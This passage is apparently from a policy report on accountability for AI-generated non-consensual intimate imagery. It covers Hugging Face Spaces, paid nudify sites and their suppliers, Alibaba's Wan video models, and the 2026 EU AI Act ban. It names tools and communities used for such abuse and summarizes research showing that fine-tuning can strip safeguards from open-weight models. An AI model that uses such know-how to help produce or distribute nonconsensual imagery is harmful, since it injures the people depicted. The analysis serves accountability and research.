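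Some Spaces are even easier to find. AI Forensics reports that a simple search for Spaces tagged "not safe for work" brought up tools for undressing people in photographs, and that Hugging Face hosted and powered them. It also found posts on the site that compared commercial nudify services by price, how well they preserved a person's face and how convincing the bodies looked. Hugging Face's staff could have found these pages without scanning any output.

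On 5 August 2026, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can generate non-consensual intimate imagery. It had run the prototype on Spaces and identified some that could. Hugging Face's statement was about filtering individual requests, so these findings don't refute it. But the company could test a Space once when it goes up and again when its code changes, without reading what visitors type.

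Hugging Face would still have to decide what to do with the test results. A tool that can undress someone in a photo may also be useful for ordinary editing, and if seven of the nine leading models fail such a test, removing every Space that uses them would eliminate a large share of photo-editing Spaces. Requiring an output filter would be less drastic, but it would also block some lawful images, including consensual erotic ones, which AI Forensics says it does not oppose in principle.

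AI Forensics says it does not accuse Hugging Face of being the source of the tools or the imagery, and it draws no legal conclusions. That is fair, because Hugging Face did not write the Spaces. But the company contributes more to a picture made in a Space than to one made from a downloaded file, and it can stop a Space at any time. It has also known about the specific problem since at least July 2026, when AI Forensics sent it the findings before publication and included some of its feedback in the report. The case for holding Hugging Face accountable is therefore considerably stronger for Spaces than for stored models.

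### Questions from Congress and from France

Hassan wrote to Hugging Face on 30 July, two days after the audit came out. She asked how victims can report a tool and what review an image-editing Space went through before the public could use it. She also asked how many hosted tools the company has identified as able to generate these images, and how many it has removed or otherwise acted against. Finally, she asked whether Hugging Face ever tried to filter prompts or scan outputs and, if so, what exactly prevented it. An answer would make it possible to check the claim of technical impossibility.

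Hugging Face is also asked to describe how Spaces are built and what role the company, the Space operator, the model's developer and any outside service provider each have in preventing misuse. Without a clear division of responsibility, the developer can say that a service should have filters, the operator can say that the model came without them, and the host can say that it wrote neither the model nor the code. Regulators and victims could later hold Hugging Face to a written answer.

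Hassan's letter mentions no penalty for missing its August deadline. In Bovens's terms, Hassan is questioning an actor without attaching consequences. European authorities may be able to do more. According to Loupia, France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police service that receives reports of illegal online content.

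### The companies that supply paid nudify sites

Paid nudify sites openly offer to undress people in photographs, which a visitor to a general image editor has to request. The business is older than Stable Diffusion. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* describes a 2019 undressing program with more than 95,000 active users, which could not produce pictures of men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* dates the important change to 2023, when general-purpose AI models made it possible to use an internet connection and a single photograph to target any woman.

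A paid site needs more commercial partners than a free Space does, because it has to rent servers, attract customers and take payments. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* reports an audit of 85 nudify sites by Indicator, a news site. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites, and Google's sign-in service worked on 53 of the 85. Indicator estimated that the whole trade was worth more than $36 million.

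Some of these suppliers have more power over a site than others. A site that loses Google's sign-in can ask customers for an email address and password instead, but losing its host can force it to close. MrDeepFakes, a site for sharing sexual deepfakes that had more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025. It said that a critical service provider had permanently ended its service and that it was closing because of the resulting data loss. Nobody has publicly identified the provider, so it is unclear whether it withdrew because of the content.

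Suppliers such as Amazon and Cloudflare also serve so many websites that they cannot be expected to have looked at each one. That excuse weakens once somebody gives them a list of 85 addresses. Checking those sites is much easier than judging the general image editors on Hugging Face, because nudify sites advertise their purpose.

Social media companies and search engines bring customers to nudify services. The research firm Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 of these services in September 2023. Links promoting them on Reddit and X had increased by 2,000% that year. Journalists at 404 Media and Indicator documented thousands of advertisements for them on Instagram. An audit of Google, Yahoo and Bing found that searches for such tools returned at least one nudify service in the first twenty results.

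Traffic to nudify apps has continued, with YouTube and X directing more than 5.7 million users to them between December 2025 and March 2026, according to OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse*. That page is an AI-written summary of a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies online harms, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. If it is right, the two platforms, whose rules prohibit this content, sent the apps an average of about 1.4 million visitors a month.

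The 47 attorneys general who wrote to payment firms in 2025 also wrote to search companies. They complained that searches led directly to the tools, or to articles ranking them, without any warning. A search engine can reduce the number of people who find out how easy these pictures are to make, even though it takes no part in making them.

### Customers who recruit customers

Nudify companies also pay their users to advertise. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) studied six Reddit forums about sexual AI content and a recurring discussion on the message board 4chan. The data consist of 78,308 Reddit posts and comments and 282,154 4chan comments, covering 165 days between June and November 2025.

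On Reddit, 3,683 posts and comments mentioned a commercial nudify app. Only one of them contained the word "consent", while two-thirds contained a referral link, which earns the poster credits on the app when a new customer signs up through it. Promoters posted such links only 2.4 times on average, so the typical promoter was not a professional marketer. Of the people who mentioned an app, 27% linked to more than one app. Medeiros and colleagues suspect that automated accounts posted some of the links.

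The companies control this recruitment because they decide whether to award credits. In October 2025, the most frequently promoted app changed its terms so that it could cancel rewards and remove credits. Mentions of the app then fell sharply, and most of the later ones came from users complaining about lost credits. Some promoters moved to other apps. This single case suggests, but does not prove, that much of the promotion would stop if companies stopped awarding credits.

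4chan users preferred to run open-weight models themselves. Medeiros and colleagues counted 13,834 comments that mentioned LoRA adapters and 10,009 that mentioned models, but only 284 about commercial nudify products. Experienced users taught beginners to set up the software. Of 71 named users who began in other roles and later posted generated images, 40 had previously interacted with one of these teachers.

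Other users fulfilled only 62 of 17,702 requests for ready-made pictures, although that number is uncertain because software labelled the comments. The software was much less accurate at recognising what a commenter was doing (0.68, where 1 is perfect) than at recognising a mention of a tool (0.92). It also searched only text, so it could have missed a picture posted without explanation. If requests do rarely succeed, someone who cannot make these pictures has good reason to learn how or to pay a nudify site.

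Medeiros and colleagues conclude that US law covers only the people who post intimate images and the platforms that display them, not the people who promote the tools or teach others to use them, or the companies that make them. This is broadly true of the federal Take It Down Act, but too broad a claim about US law as a whole. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* reports that the San Francisco City Attorney sued 16 nudify sites in 2024 and that ten have closed. The sites had received more than 200 million visits.

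Arkansas went further in 2025 by letting its attorney general sue providers and developers of image-generation technology that lacked reasonable safeguards and was used to create a sexual deepfake. If the deepfake was made with a Space, that wording might cover both the Space's author and the model's developer. Hugging Face could argue that it was neither the provider nor the developer, but this would be harder if its own computers had generated the picture.

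### Which models the paid sites run

Many people assume, with good reason, that nudify sites run open-weight models. Open weights are free to download and can be fine-tuned to produce nudity, and no company checks the requests. The timing also fits, since Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 and the sites grew after 2023. The AI Forensics test confirms that several models available in Spaces can do what the sites sell.

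All of this evidence is circumstantial. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* states that no known study has yet examined the relationship between nudify apps and the models they use. Operators say on their sites that they use generative AI, but not which model. An operator could have trained a specialised model, as the makers of the 2019 program did, or be sending requests to a closed model whose safeguards fail.

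The 4chan discussions are no substitute, because they are mostly about people who run models at home. Even in those discussions, Grok, which people use through xAI's own services, accounted for 12.9% of the comments that mentioned a model, and Stable Diffusion for 11.7%.

Evidence is missing partly because of how a service works. Horwitz and colleagues can trace a model's parent by comparing weights, but they need the model file, and a nudify site keeps that file on a private server and sends customers only the finished picture. Spaces are easier to investigate. AI Forensics could read their code, identify the models behind them, and connect a particular model to a service that people could use.

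A woman who found a fake nude of herself made by a paid site could build a case against the operator, if she could identify it, and could complain to its host and payment firm. A claim against the developer of the base model would be much harder, because she couldn't show which model the site had used without the operator's server records, and she would probably need a court order to see them.

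## Wan 2.x: how far misuse follows from the developer's choices

Customers of a paid nudify site receive only the finished picture, so outsiders can rarely tell which model made it. Researchers know more about sexual deepfake videos, many of which come from Wan 2.x, a family of open-weight models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The first Wan 2.x model appeared two and a half years after Stable Diffusion, when researchers and journalists had already written a lot about the misuse of image models. Wan is therefore the closest test of whether the same pattern of misuse recurs and how much of it a developer could have prevented.

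### What Alibaba released

Alibaba (2025) announced on 26 February that anyone could download four versions of Wan 2.1. Two make video from text alone, and the other two can start from a picture. The company argued that few businesses can afford to train such models, and that open access would let more businesses produce video cheaply. The smallest version needs only 8.19 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to the team's technical report, *Wan* (2025).

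The versions that start from a picture need only one photograph of a person, as the image-editing Spaces do. Someone targeting the woman in the earlier example might still want an adapter that improves explicit scenes in general, but the adapter's maker could have made it without ever seeing her.

Hobbyists were sharing pornographic clips made with Wan about a day after its release, according to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*. Members of a Telegram channel for non-consensual imagery were also praising the model. They had previously favoured HunyuanVideo, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Tencent.

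According to the technical report's only sentence about sexual content, an internal model scored all the training data and the team filtered out inappropriate material. The report doesn't give the threshold or the amount removed. The European Open Source AI Index's *Wan* entry records no explicit description of the data's sources. Thiel could audit LAION-5B because LAION had published its list of links, but nobody outside Alibaba can audit Wan's training data in the same way.

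Alibaba released Wan 2.2 on 28 July 2025. The Hugging Face page for *Wan2.2-T2V-A14B* says users are "fully accountable" for their use of the models. It also says they must not share content that harms people, and refers them to the licence for the full list of restrictions. But the licence is Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for. The page also names no body that could call users to account, so its statement doesn't make anyone accountable in Bovens's sense.

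Alibaba has since stopped releasing the weights of its main video models. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reported that versions 2.1 and 2.2 had more than 30 million downloads between them by April 2026, but that 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 were available only as paid services. Wan 3.0 opened for public testing in August 2026 on Alibaba's own services, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里云发布Wan3.0视频生成模型* (2026). Jordamøn attributes the change to Alibaba's revenue targets for its cloud business, not to concern about misuse.

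### How researchers measured the misuse

In a study published in December 2025 and since revised, Kamachee and colleagues argue that a developer "foreseeably" contributes to avoidable harm if it trains a photorealistic video model without effectively filtering out sexual material, doesn't add adequate safeguards after training, and then releases the weights. Platforms that don't look for and remove models designed for abuse amplify the harm.

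To see which models people use for explicit content, they started with general-purpose video models that had more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, and grouped them into ten families. They then searched for each family's name on three ordinary Reddit forums and three explicit ones, on Civitai, and on the site that archives Civitai's models. For each family they calculated two shares and a ratio:

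explicit share = explicit hits for the family ÷ explicit hits for all the families compared

ratio = explicit share ÷ non-explicit share

The non-explicit share works the same way. A ratio above 1 means that a family accounts for more of the explicit hits than of the ordinary ones. Wan's results were:

| What the search counted | Explicit share | Non-explicit share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search hits on Reddit | 40.1% | 15.8% | 2.54 |
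| Models on Civitai and the archive | 62.0% | 41.2% | 1.50 |
| Videos on Civitai | 94.1% | 90.6% | 1.04 |

The 62.0% is Wan's share of the explicit models, not the share of Wan models that are explicit. If the searches found 1,000 explicit models and 10,000 ordinary ones, Wan would have 620 of the first and 4,120 of the second. Only 13% of its models would then be explicit, even though its ratio would still be 1.50.

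The figures for videos hardly support the claim that people use Wan disproportionately for explicit content. Wan's share of ordinary videos was already so high that the ratio of its explicit share to its ordinary share could not have exceeded 1.10, even if every explicit video on the site had been made with Wan. Kamachee and colleagues also searched for the two kinds of video differently. They found explicit videos with three search words, but counted ordinary ones by leaving the search box empty and switching on the site's filter. That difference alone could account for a gap of 3.5 percentage points. The safer conclusion is that people on Civitai used Wan for nearly all their videos, explicit or not.

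The Reddit gap is much larger, but the search was crude. "Wan" is also part of a Star Wars character's name, and a post that mentions a model may not contain any video made with it. A footnote comparing Wan with xAI's Grok gives Wan a Reddit ratio of 1.39 instead of 2.54, without explaining the difference. Both ratios are above 1, so the direction of the finding is the same, but its size is uncertain.

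The study names three other families as disproportionately explicit: Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video. Their results are less consistent than Wan's. LTX-Video's ratio was 2.33 for models but 0.04 on Reddit and 0.17 for videos. HunyuanVideo's ratio was above 1 only for videos. Wan is the only family above 1 on all three measures, so the case against it is the strongest of the four.

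### Explicit videos and non-consensual ones

Kamachee and colleagues counted explicit content of every kind because looking for NCII would have raised ethical and legal problems. They acknowledge assuming that a model popular for explicit content is also popular for NCII. But an explicit video may show a cartoon character, an invented adult or a real person who consented. If people who make lawful erotica prefer one model and people who make deepfakes prefer another, the ratios would point to the wrong developer.

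Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) provide more direct evidence in *From Celebrities to Anyone*. Over 41 days in early 2026, they collected 8,203 videos from a 4chan board where people request sexual images of real people. They checked 200 by hand, found that over 98% of those were AI-generated sexual content, and treated the whole set as non-consensual. They then used a commercial detector on five frames of each video to estimate which model had made it. The detector attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to Hunyuan, the next most common. About 60% of the videos showed people who were not celebrities.

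This is good evidence that Wan was the main tool for making sexual deepfake videos in at least one community. It doesn't show that people use Wan disproportionately for abuse, because Cui and colleagues had no ordinary videos to compare. If people also used Wan for about two-thirds of all harmless AI videos, its share on 4chan would simply reflect its popularity. Their single figure for Wan may also include videos from the newer versions that Alibaba runs as a service.

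Closed services can cause the same harm. 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* investigated several video generators and found that most of the non-consensual videos came from mainstream tools run by well-funded companies. Those companies could have refused the requests, which Alibaba cannot do once someone has downloaded its models.

### Mochi 1 and the problem of comparison

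Mochi 1, an open-weight video model from the American company Genmo, had 13.6% of the ordinary model hits in Kamachee and colleagues' search but only 0.7% of the explicit ones. Genmo describes no precautions in its published material, though one would expect it to have taken more than Alibaba if misuse depended mainly on a developer's safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues checked each developer's reports for filtering, safeguards added after training, tests for sexual content, staged release and a licence that prohibits NCII. The table compares what they found for five of the ten families with the ratios from their searches.

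| Model family | What the developer reported | Ratio on Reddit | Ratio for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | One sentence on filtering | 2.54 | 1.50 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Two licence sections prohibiting NCII | 1.90 | 0.89 |
| CogVideoX | Unspecified filtering and tests, mentioned by email | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Cosmos | Tests for sexual content and one sentence prohibiting NCII | 0.01 | 0.83 |
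| Mochi 1 | Nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The reports don't predict the ratios. Safeguards may still be useful, because a developer may have filtered its data carefully without saying so. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and got one brief reply, from the developer of CogVideoX. They acknowledge that they couldn't directly analyse how safeguards relate to later harm. The study's subtitle, *How Company Choices Predictably Shape Misuse Patterns*, therefore overstates what its data show.

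Popularity explains only part of the contrast. Mochi 1 had about a third as many ordinary model hits as Wan, but only about 1/89 as many explicit ones. Quality probably matters more. Makers of explicit video want realistic bodies and complex movement, and Alibaba advertised Wan 2.1 as the only open model in the top five of a leading video benchmark. In addition, Genmo released Mochi 1 as a text-to-video model, which is less useful for animating a photograph of a particular person. Once hobbyists have made adapters and written guides for one model, newcomers have good reason to choose it too.

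The search terms may also have exaggerated the contrast. Mochi is a Japanese rice cake and a common name for pets and cartoon characters, so some of the ordinary hits may be unrelated to Genmo's model.

If quality is the main explanation, Alibaba's most important decision was to release the weights of an unusually good model, regardless of what it filtered. Deliberately making the model worse was hardly an option, but Alibaba could have kept it on its own servers, as it did with later versions.

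### Whether better filtering would have helped

Three generations of Stable Diffusion offer a better comparison, because the same company was involved in all of them. The makers of version 1 did not filter sexual images out of the training data. Stability AI did so for version 2, but appears to have included them again for XL. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for three explicit terms and found at least 179,000 hits for version 1 and 300,000 for XL, but only 128 for version 2.

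Most of this drop came from people building far fewer models of any kind on version 2. Version 1 had 37,075 explicit fine-tuned models, or 0.49 for every ordinary one. Version 2 had 186, or 0.20 for every ordinary one. Those ratios imply about 76,000 ordinary models for version 1 and about 930 for version 2. Explicit models were therefore about 200 times rarer for version 2, and ordinary ones about 80 times rarer.

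The filter may still have been the reason they stayed away. Reddit users complained that version 2 was poor at nudity, celebrities and artists' styles, and one wrote that people had abandoned it because it couldn't produce explicit content. If so, the filter reduced misuse partly by making the model unpopular. That would benefit potential victims, but it also gives developers who want a popular model a reason not to filter well.

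In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of filtering by training the same image model on collections that differed in their share of unsafe pictures. They generated 10,000 pictures with each version, mostly from prompts designed to produce unsafe results, and used a classifier to judge them.

| Unsafe pictures in the training data | Unsafe pictures generated |
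|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Removing all the flagged pictures from the training collection in which they made up 1.2% cut unsafe output by about a fifth, with no measurable loss of quality. The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a collection of 1 million instead of 8 million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. With harmless prompts, about 1% of pictures were unsafe regardless of the training data, so ordinary users would hardly notice whether a developer had filtered it.

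"Unsafe" covered nine categories in this experiment, including weapons and violence, so the effect on sexual images alone could be larger or smaller. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the fully filtered model on only safe images, its unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points, more than twice the reduction that filtering had achieved. A fine-tuner who means no harm can therefore undo the benefit of a developer's filtering without noticing.

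Filters also miss some images. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* tested more than twenty ways of detecting children in pictures, and the best caught 94%. At that rate, a collection of billions of images would still include millions that show children. The filtered models were also worse at depicting harmless subjects such as playgrounds. Friedrich and colleagues' finding that filtering does not make models worse may therefore hold only for material that ordinary users rarely ask for.

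### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

With open weights, how hard a model's refusals are to remove matters more than whether it refuses on the day of release. The most encouraging results come from language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering the data before training made a model more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best safeguards added afterwards did. The protection lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (small pieces of text). Stephen Casper is an author of both this paper and the study of Wan, so the two are not independent support for filtering. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also describes strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, though it calls protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem.

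These results may not carry over to sexual imagery. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of technical knowledge, such as virology, and is less durable against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. An image model trained on billions of pictures of clothed people needs little further training to generate naked ones, and examples for fine-tuning are easy to find.

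Other researchers have tried to make finished image models resist harmful fine-tuning. The method in *GIFT* (2025) blocked relearning of explicit content in the paper's tests, while still letting the model learn from safe pictures. Kamachee and colleagues cite it as a sign of progress, noting that it held for up to 2,500 training steps. A later evaluation, *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026), tested four such methods and found that they could fail when an attacker departed from the conditions the designers had assumed.

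Alibaba could not have made Wan safe to release in February 2025, because nobody knew how to. But it could have made misuse harder and tested how easily fine-tuning could restore the model's ability to generate sexual content. None of the ten developers mentions such a test, although fine-tuned versions account for much of the misuse.

### The case for open release

A defender of Alibaba could start by arguing that Wan is a general-purpose model. Its ability to animate people convincingly is useful for advertisements, films and lessons as well as for deepfakes. Sexual content can also be lawful. Kamachee and colleagues accept both points and add that some jurisdictions are likely to treat consensual nudification as protected speech.

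Open release also has benefits that a paid service can't fully replace. Casper and colleagues say it supports independent research and spreads power more widely. They cite the Chinese language model DeepSeek R1, whose release let outside researchers study the safety of a nearly state-of-the-art system. Much of the research on filters and fine-tuning would be impossible without access to model weights. Kamachee and colleagues don't conclude that open-weight models do more harm than good, and they don't call for a ban.

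None of this explains why Alibaba had to release the weights with so little information about safeguards. Researchers and small businesses would have lost little if Alibaba had published the results of its filtering, or first run Wan as a service for a few months to see how people used it. A small university group might not be able to afford that, but Alibaba owns a cloud company.

Other people chose to misuse the model, as Alibaba's defenders can also point out. If Alibaba did filter its data, a fine-tuner may have put the sexual content back, and a user then supplied the photograph. Both are more to blame than Alibaba, and the user is the most to blame. But their choices don't cancel the developer's responsibility when a precaution is meant to prevent exactly those choices. Similarly, a pharmacist who leaves the drug cabinet unlocked is partly at fault if someone steals from it.

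Kamachee and colleagues dispute the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that one developer's restraint is pointless when other models are available. They cite research on piracy, where removing links from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14%. They expect obstacles to work well against deepfakes because many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. The piracy comparison supports action by hosts and search engines more than filtering by developers, since removing a link makes a film harder to find but doesn't change the film. Obstacles also work less well against committed users. Cui and colleagues found that 4chan users shared nearly all their explicit models through an archive, and that other sites had deleted 63% of those models at least once.

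Withholding Wan could have reduced misuse, even though HunyuanVideo was already available. People switched to Wan within days of its release and were still using it a year later, which is some evidence that a better model can affect misuse even when an adequate one exists.

### What foreseeability adds to a map

A map of the supply chain would link Alibaba to Wan 2.1 and Wan 2.2 in the same way as it links CompVis to Stable Diffusion. The cases differ in how foreseeable misuse was, which depends on what the developer knew, or should have known, when it released each model.

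CompVis had a general warning in August 2022 that people might generate horrible things. By February 2025, Alibaba could draw on more than two years of evidence about open-weight image models. Its team knew the earlier work well enough to use a LAION classifier on its own training data, and its decision to filter sexual content suggests it had considered the risk. By July 2025, Alibaba also had evidence about Wan itself, because 404 Media had reported the misuse of version 2.1 five months earlier. Alibaba then released a stronger version, and Kamachee and colleagues found no additional safeguard in its documentation.

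With Wan 2.2, Alibaba meets even Fraser and Suzor's strict condition that the responsible party must have knowledge and control at the same time. Before 28 July, it had good reason to know what people were doing with the previous version, and it still controlled the new one. The case for holding Alibaba responsible for misuse of Wan 2.1 is weaker, because it had to infer the risk from other companies' models.

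Foreseeability has to mean what a careful developer would have known, not just what a company admits to knowing. Otherwise Alibaba's single sentence about filtering would count as proof that it foresaw the danger, while Genmo would benefit from having written nothing.

But foreseeability alone does not establish responsibility. Camera makers can foresee that some customers will take abusive pictures, and few people would blame them for selling cameras. The developer must also have had a precaution available that would have prevented enough harm to justify the burden it imposed. On this point the case against Alibaba is incomplete. Alibaba could have delayed or withheld the weights, which would have worked but would also have deprived lawful users of them. Better filtering would have affected those users much less, but nobody has shown how much abuse it would have prevented. The legal test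 may differ from this one.

The evidence justifies asking Alibaba how much sexual material its filter removed, whether anyone tested Wan after fine-tuning, and what changes it considered before releasing version 2.2. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to the company for details of its safeguards and received no reply.

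## The EU ban of December 2026: which actors in the chain have duties

Since 2 December 2026, authorities in the European Union have been able to fine anyone who supplies an AI system that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, if the supplier intended such images or failed to guard against them. Liability depends partly on what the supplier could foresee, so the questions about Alibaba's release of Wan 2.2 would now have legal consequences in Europe. But the ban applies to AI systems, and it is unclear whether a file of weights counts as an AI system.

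### What the two prohibitions cover

The ban amends the 2024 AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 5 of the Act lists forbidden practices, such as social scoring. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, except where national law gives someone a right to do so, as it may for police investigators.

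The regulation's recitals, which explain its articles but cannot override them, narrow point (ba). "Realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, so the ban covers a believable nude in an impossible setting but not a cartoonish nude. It does not cover pictures of invented adults, or pictures that leave the intimate parts covered and show no sexual activity. It therefore does not cover most of the pictures people made by using Gemini and ChatGPT to put women in bikinis. Brightening an existing intimate photograph is also allowed, but making it more revealing is not.

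### The conditions for providers and deployers

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who put a system on the market or into service, from deployers, who use it. Under the new Article 5(1a), a provider can break the ban in two ways. One is to supply a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. The other is to supply a general system that meets all of these conditions:

- Its design, training, capabilities or features make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.
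- Users can get that outcome "without requiring significant technical modification".
- It lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the outcome reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material, so someone who generates a nude picture by accident does not break it.

The ban applies to the provider of a general system only if such material was foreseeable and the provider lacked adequate safeguards against it. The moral argument about Wan likewise required more than foreseeability. Recital 12's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and pictures, and handling complaints. It treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material.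 That standard is easier to meet than the article's, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" it.

The difference between the recital and the article matters for open weights because even complete filtering did not stop unsafe images in the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues. A developer that filtered its data as well as anyone can might therefore release an open-weight model with state-of-the-art safeguards that do not reliably prevent such images. A court that followed the recital could accept those safeguards, but one that applied the article strictly might conclude that nobody can lawfully release such a model.

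Recital 12 also takes account of how much control a provider keeps. A provider that runs its system through a platform or web interface could be expected to follow up cases of misuse. When people get around safeguards, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given the system, "including its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". A developer that cannot recall its weights would probably not be required to do so, though it might have to publish a safer version or warn hosts. This allowance concerns correction after release and does not clearly excuse a developer from taking precautions beforehand, when it still had full control.

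The phrase about significant technical modification is harder to apply. Suppose a base model draws no nudity until the user adds a popular adapter. Adding it may take only a minute, but it changes the model's behaviour considerably. If this counts as a significant modification, the ban does not require the base model's developer to guard against what adapters do. Otherwise, the developer needs safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which nobody knows how to build. Seven of the nine models in the AI Forensics audit are an easier case because they undressed a woman without any modification.

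The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. They may settle some of this in practice, but the Commission says its existing guidelines on prohibited practices are non-binding and that authoritative interpretation is left to the EU's Court of Justice.

### Fines and the authorities that can impose them

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the higher of the two applies to most companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million, and a small firm with a turnover of €2 million up to €140,000.

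This makes the fines a much smaller threat to nudify sites than the headlines suggest. Indicator estimated that the whole trade was worth about $36 million. If each of the 85 sites it examined had an equal share of that as its annual turnover, the maximum fine per site would be roughly $30,000. An order to withdraw the service would be a more serious threat.

National authorities do most of the enforcement. Germany's is the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecoms. It has received more than 40 new staff positions for its work on the AI Act (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, set up its AI Office only five months before the ban (NewsIreland.EU, 2026, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*). The Austrian Green party complained on the day of the ban that Austria had still not named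 an authority (Grüne, 2026).

The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that made the model. It would therefore supervise an image service that Alibaba ran on its own general-purpose model, while a national authority would supervise a nudify site that someone else built on the same model.

In its 2 December announcement, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the European Commission says that individuals can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court. This improves the position of the woman whose photographs a hobbyist used to train an adapter. She has no contract with anyone in the chain, but an authority can now demand an explanation from some of them based on her complaint.

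### Whether weights or an adapter count as an AI system

Both prohibitions refer only to an "AI system". Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, quote a recital of the original AI Act stating that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They become systems when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. On a literal reading, a developer that posts only the weights has supplied a component, and the ban first applies to whoever turns it into something people can use.

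The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its rules, but not those that fall under Article 5, so a free licence would not protect the developer. Its best defence is that it released only a model, which is not in itself an AI system.

Recital 12 and Article 5(1a) provide a good argument against that defence. The recital mentions open-source releases and lists data cleaning among the possible safeguards, and the article refers to a system's training and architecture. Lawmakers would have had less reason to write this if they had wanted to leave model developers out. However, the references to training make sense even if the ban does not cover bare weights, because a company such as OpenAI trains its own models and runs services on them. The mention of open-source releases also fits that reading, because such a release can be a complete program with an interface.

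Commentators read the text differently. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) recommended in October that the rules "should also cover" the misuse of open-weight models, which implies that they thought the rules did not. Köver writes that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result as a new system. Neither the new paragraphs of Article 5 nor the recitals on the ban state this, though it would be a sensible division of responsibility. Article 25 of the Act has an explicit rule on modifying systems, but Hacker and Holweg note that it concerns high-risk systems.

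Developers also rarely publish weights alone. The first Stable Diffusion release came with code for running the model and a filter for its pictures. A court would have to decide whether the weights, code and filter together made a system, or whether a system would also need something like a web page. The company's position could depend on how people reached the model, as it did in the Getty case. Black Forest Labs clearly supplies a system when it runs a model on its own website, but perhaps not when it posts the weights of another model.

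An adapter is even less like a complete system, because it does nothing without a base model. If the literal reading is right, the ban covers an app that undresses a particular woman but not an adapter made for the same purpose.

### The duties of each party in one chain

Here is how the ban would probably apply to a chain that leads to a fake nude of the woman:

| Party | Probable position under the ban | Main open question |
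|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Covered for a service it runs, probably not for bare weights | Whether weights released with code form a system |
| Adapter maker | Probably not covered for sharing the file | Whether a file made for one banned purpose counts as a system |
| Host that stores the files | Not the provider, but has duties under the Digital Services Act | Whether the adapter is illegal content |
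| Space operator | Covered as a provider and needs adequate safeguards | Whether Hugging Face shares the role when it supplies the computers |
| Nudify app operator | Covered, because undressing people is the app's purpose | What counts as reliable proof of consent |
| User | Covered if acting professionally | Whether making fake nudes at home is a purely personal activity |

The adapter maker has a second possible defence. Under the AI Act, placing something on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. A hobbyist who gives away an adapter may not be acting commercially. A Civitai member who cashes out earnings from adapters would have a weaker argument.

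A Space is much easier to classify than a file because it combines a model with a page where visitors use it. The Space's author keeps control of the code and can add a filter at any time. Hugging Face's position is less certain because it did not create the Space, but its computers may generate the pictures, and recital 12 sets higher expectations for providers that keep control through a platform. A national authority could try to treat the company as a joint provider, though nothing in the text expressly supports this.

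The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system in a personal, non-professional activity, and the 2026 regulation left that definition unchanged. A man who uses an app to make nude images of a woman at home and keeps them could rely on this exclusion, although Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app to make such images. An authority might reply that sexual abuse of another person is not a purely personal matter, particularly if he posts or sells the images. The regulation leaves national criminal law in place, so police may be able to charge him even if the AI Act does not apply.

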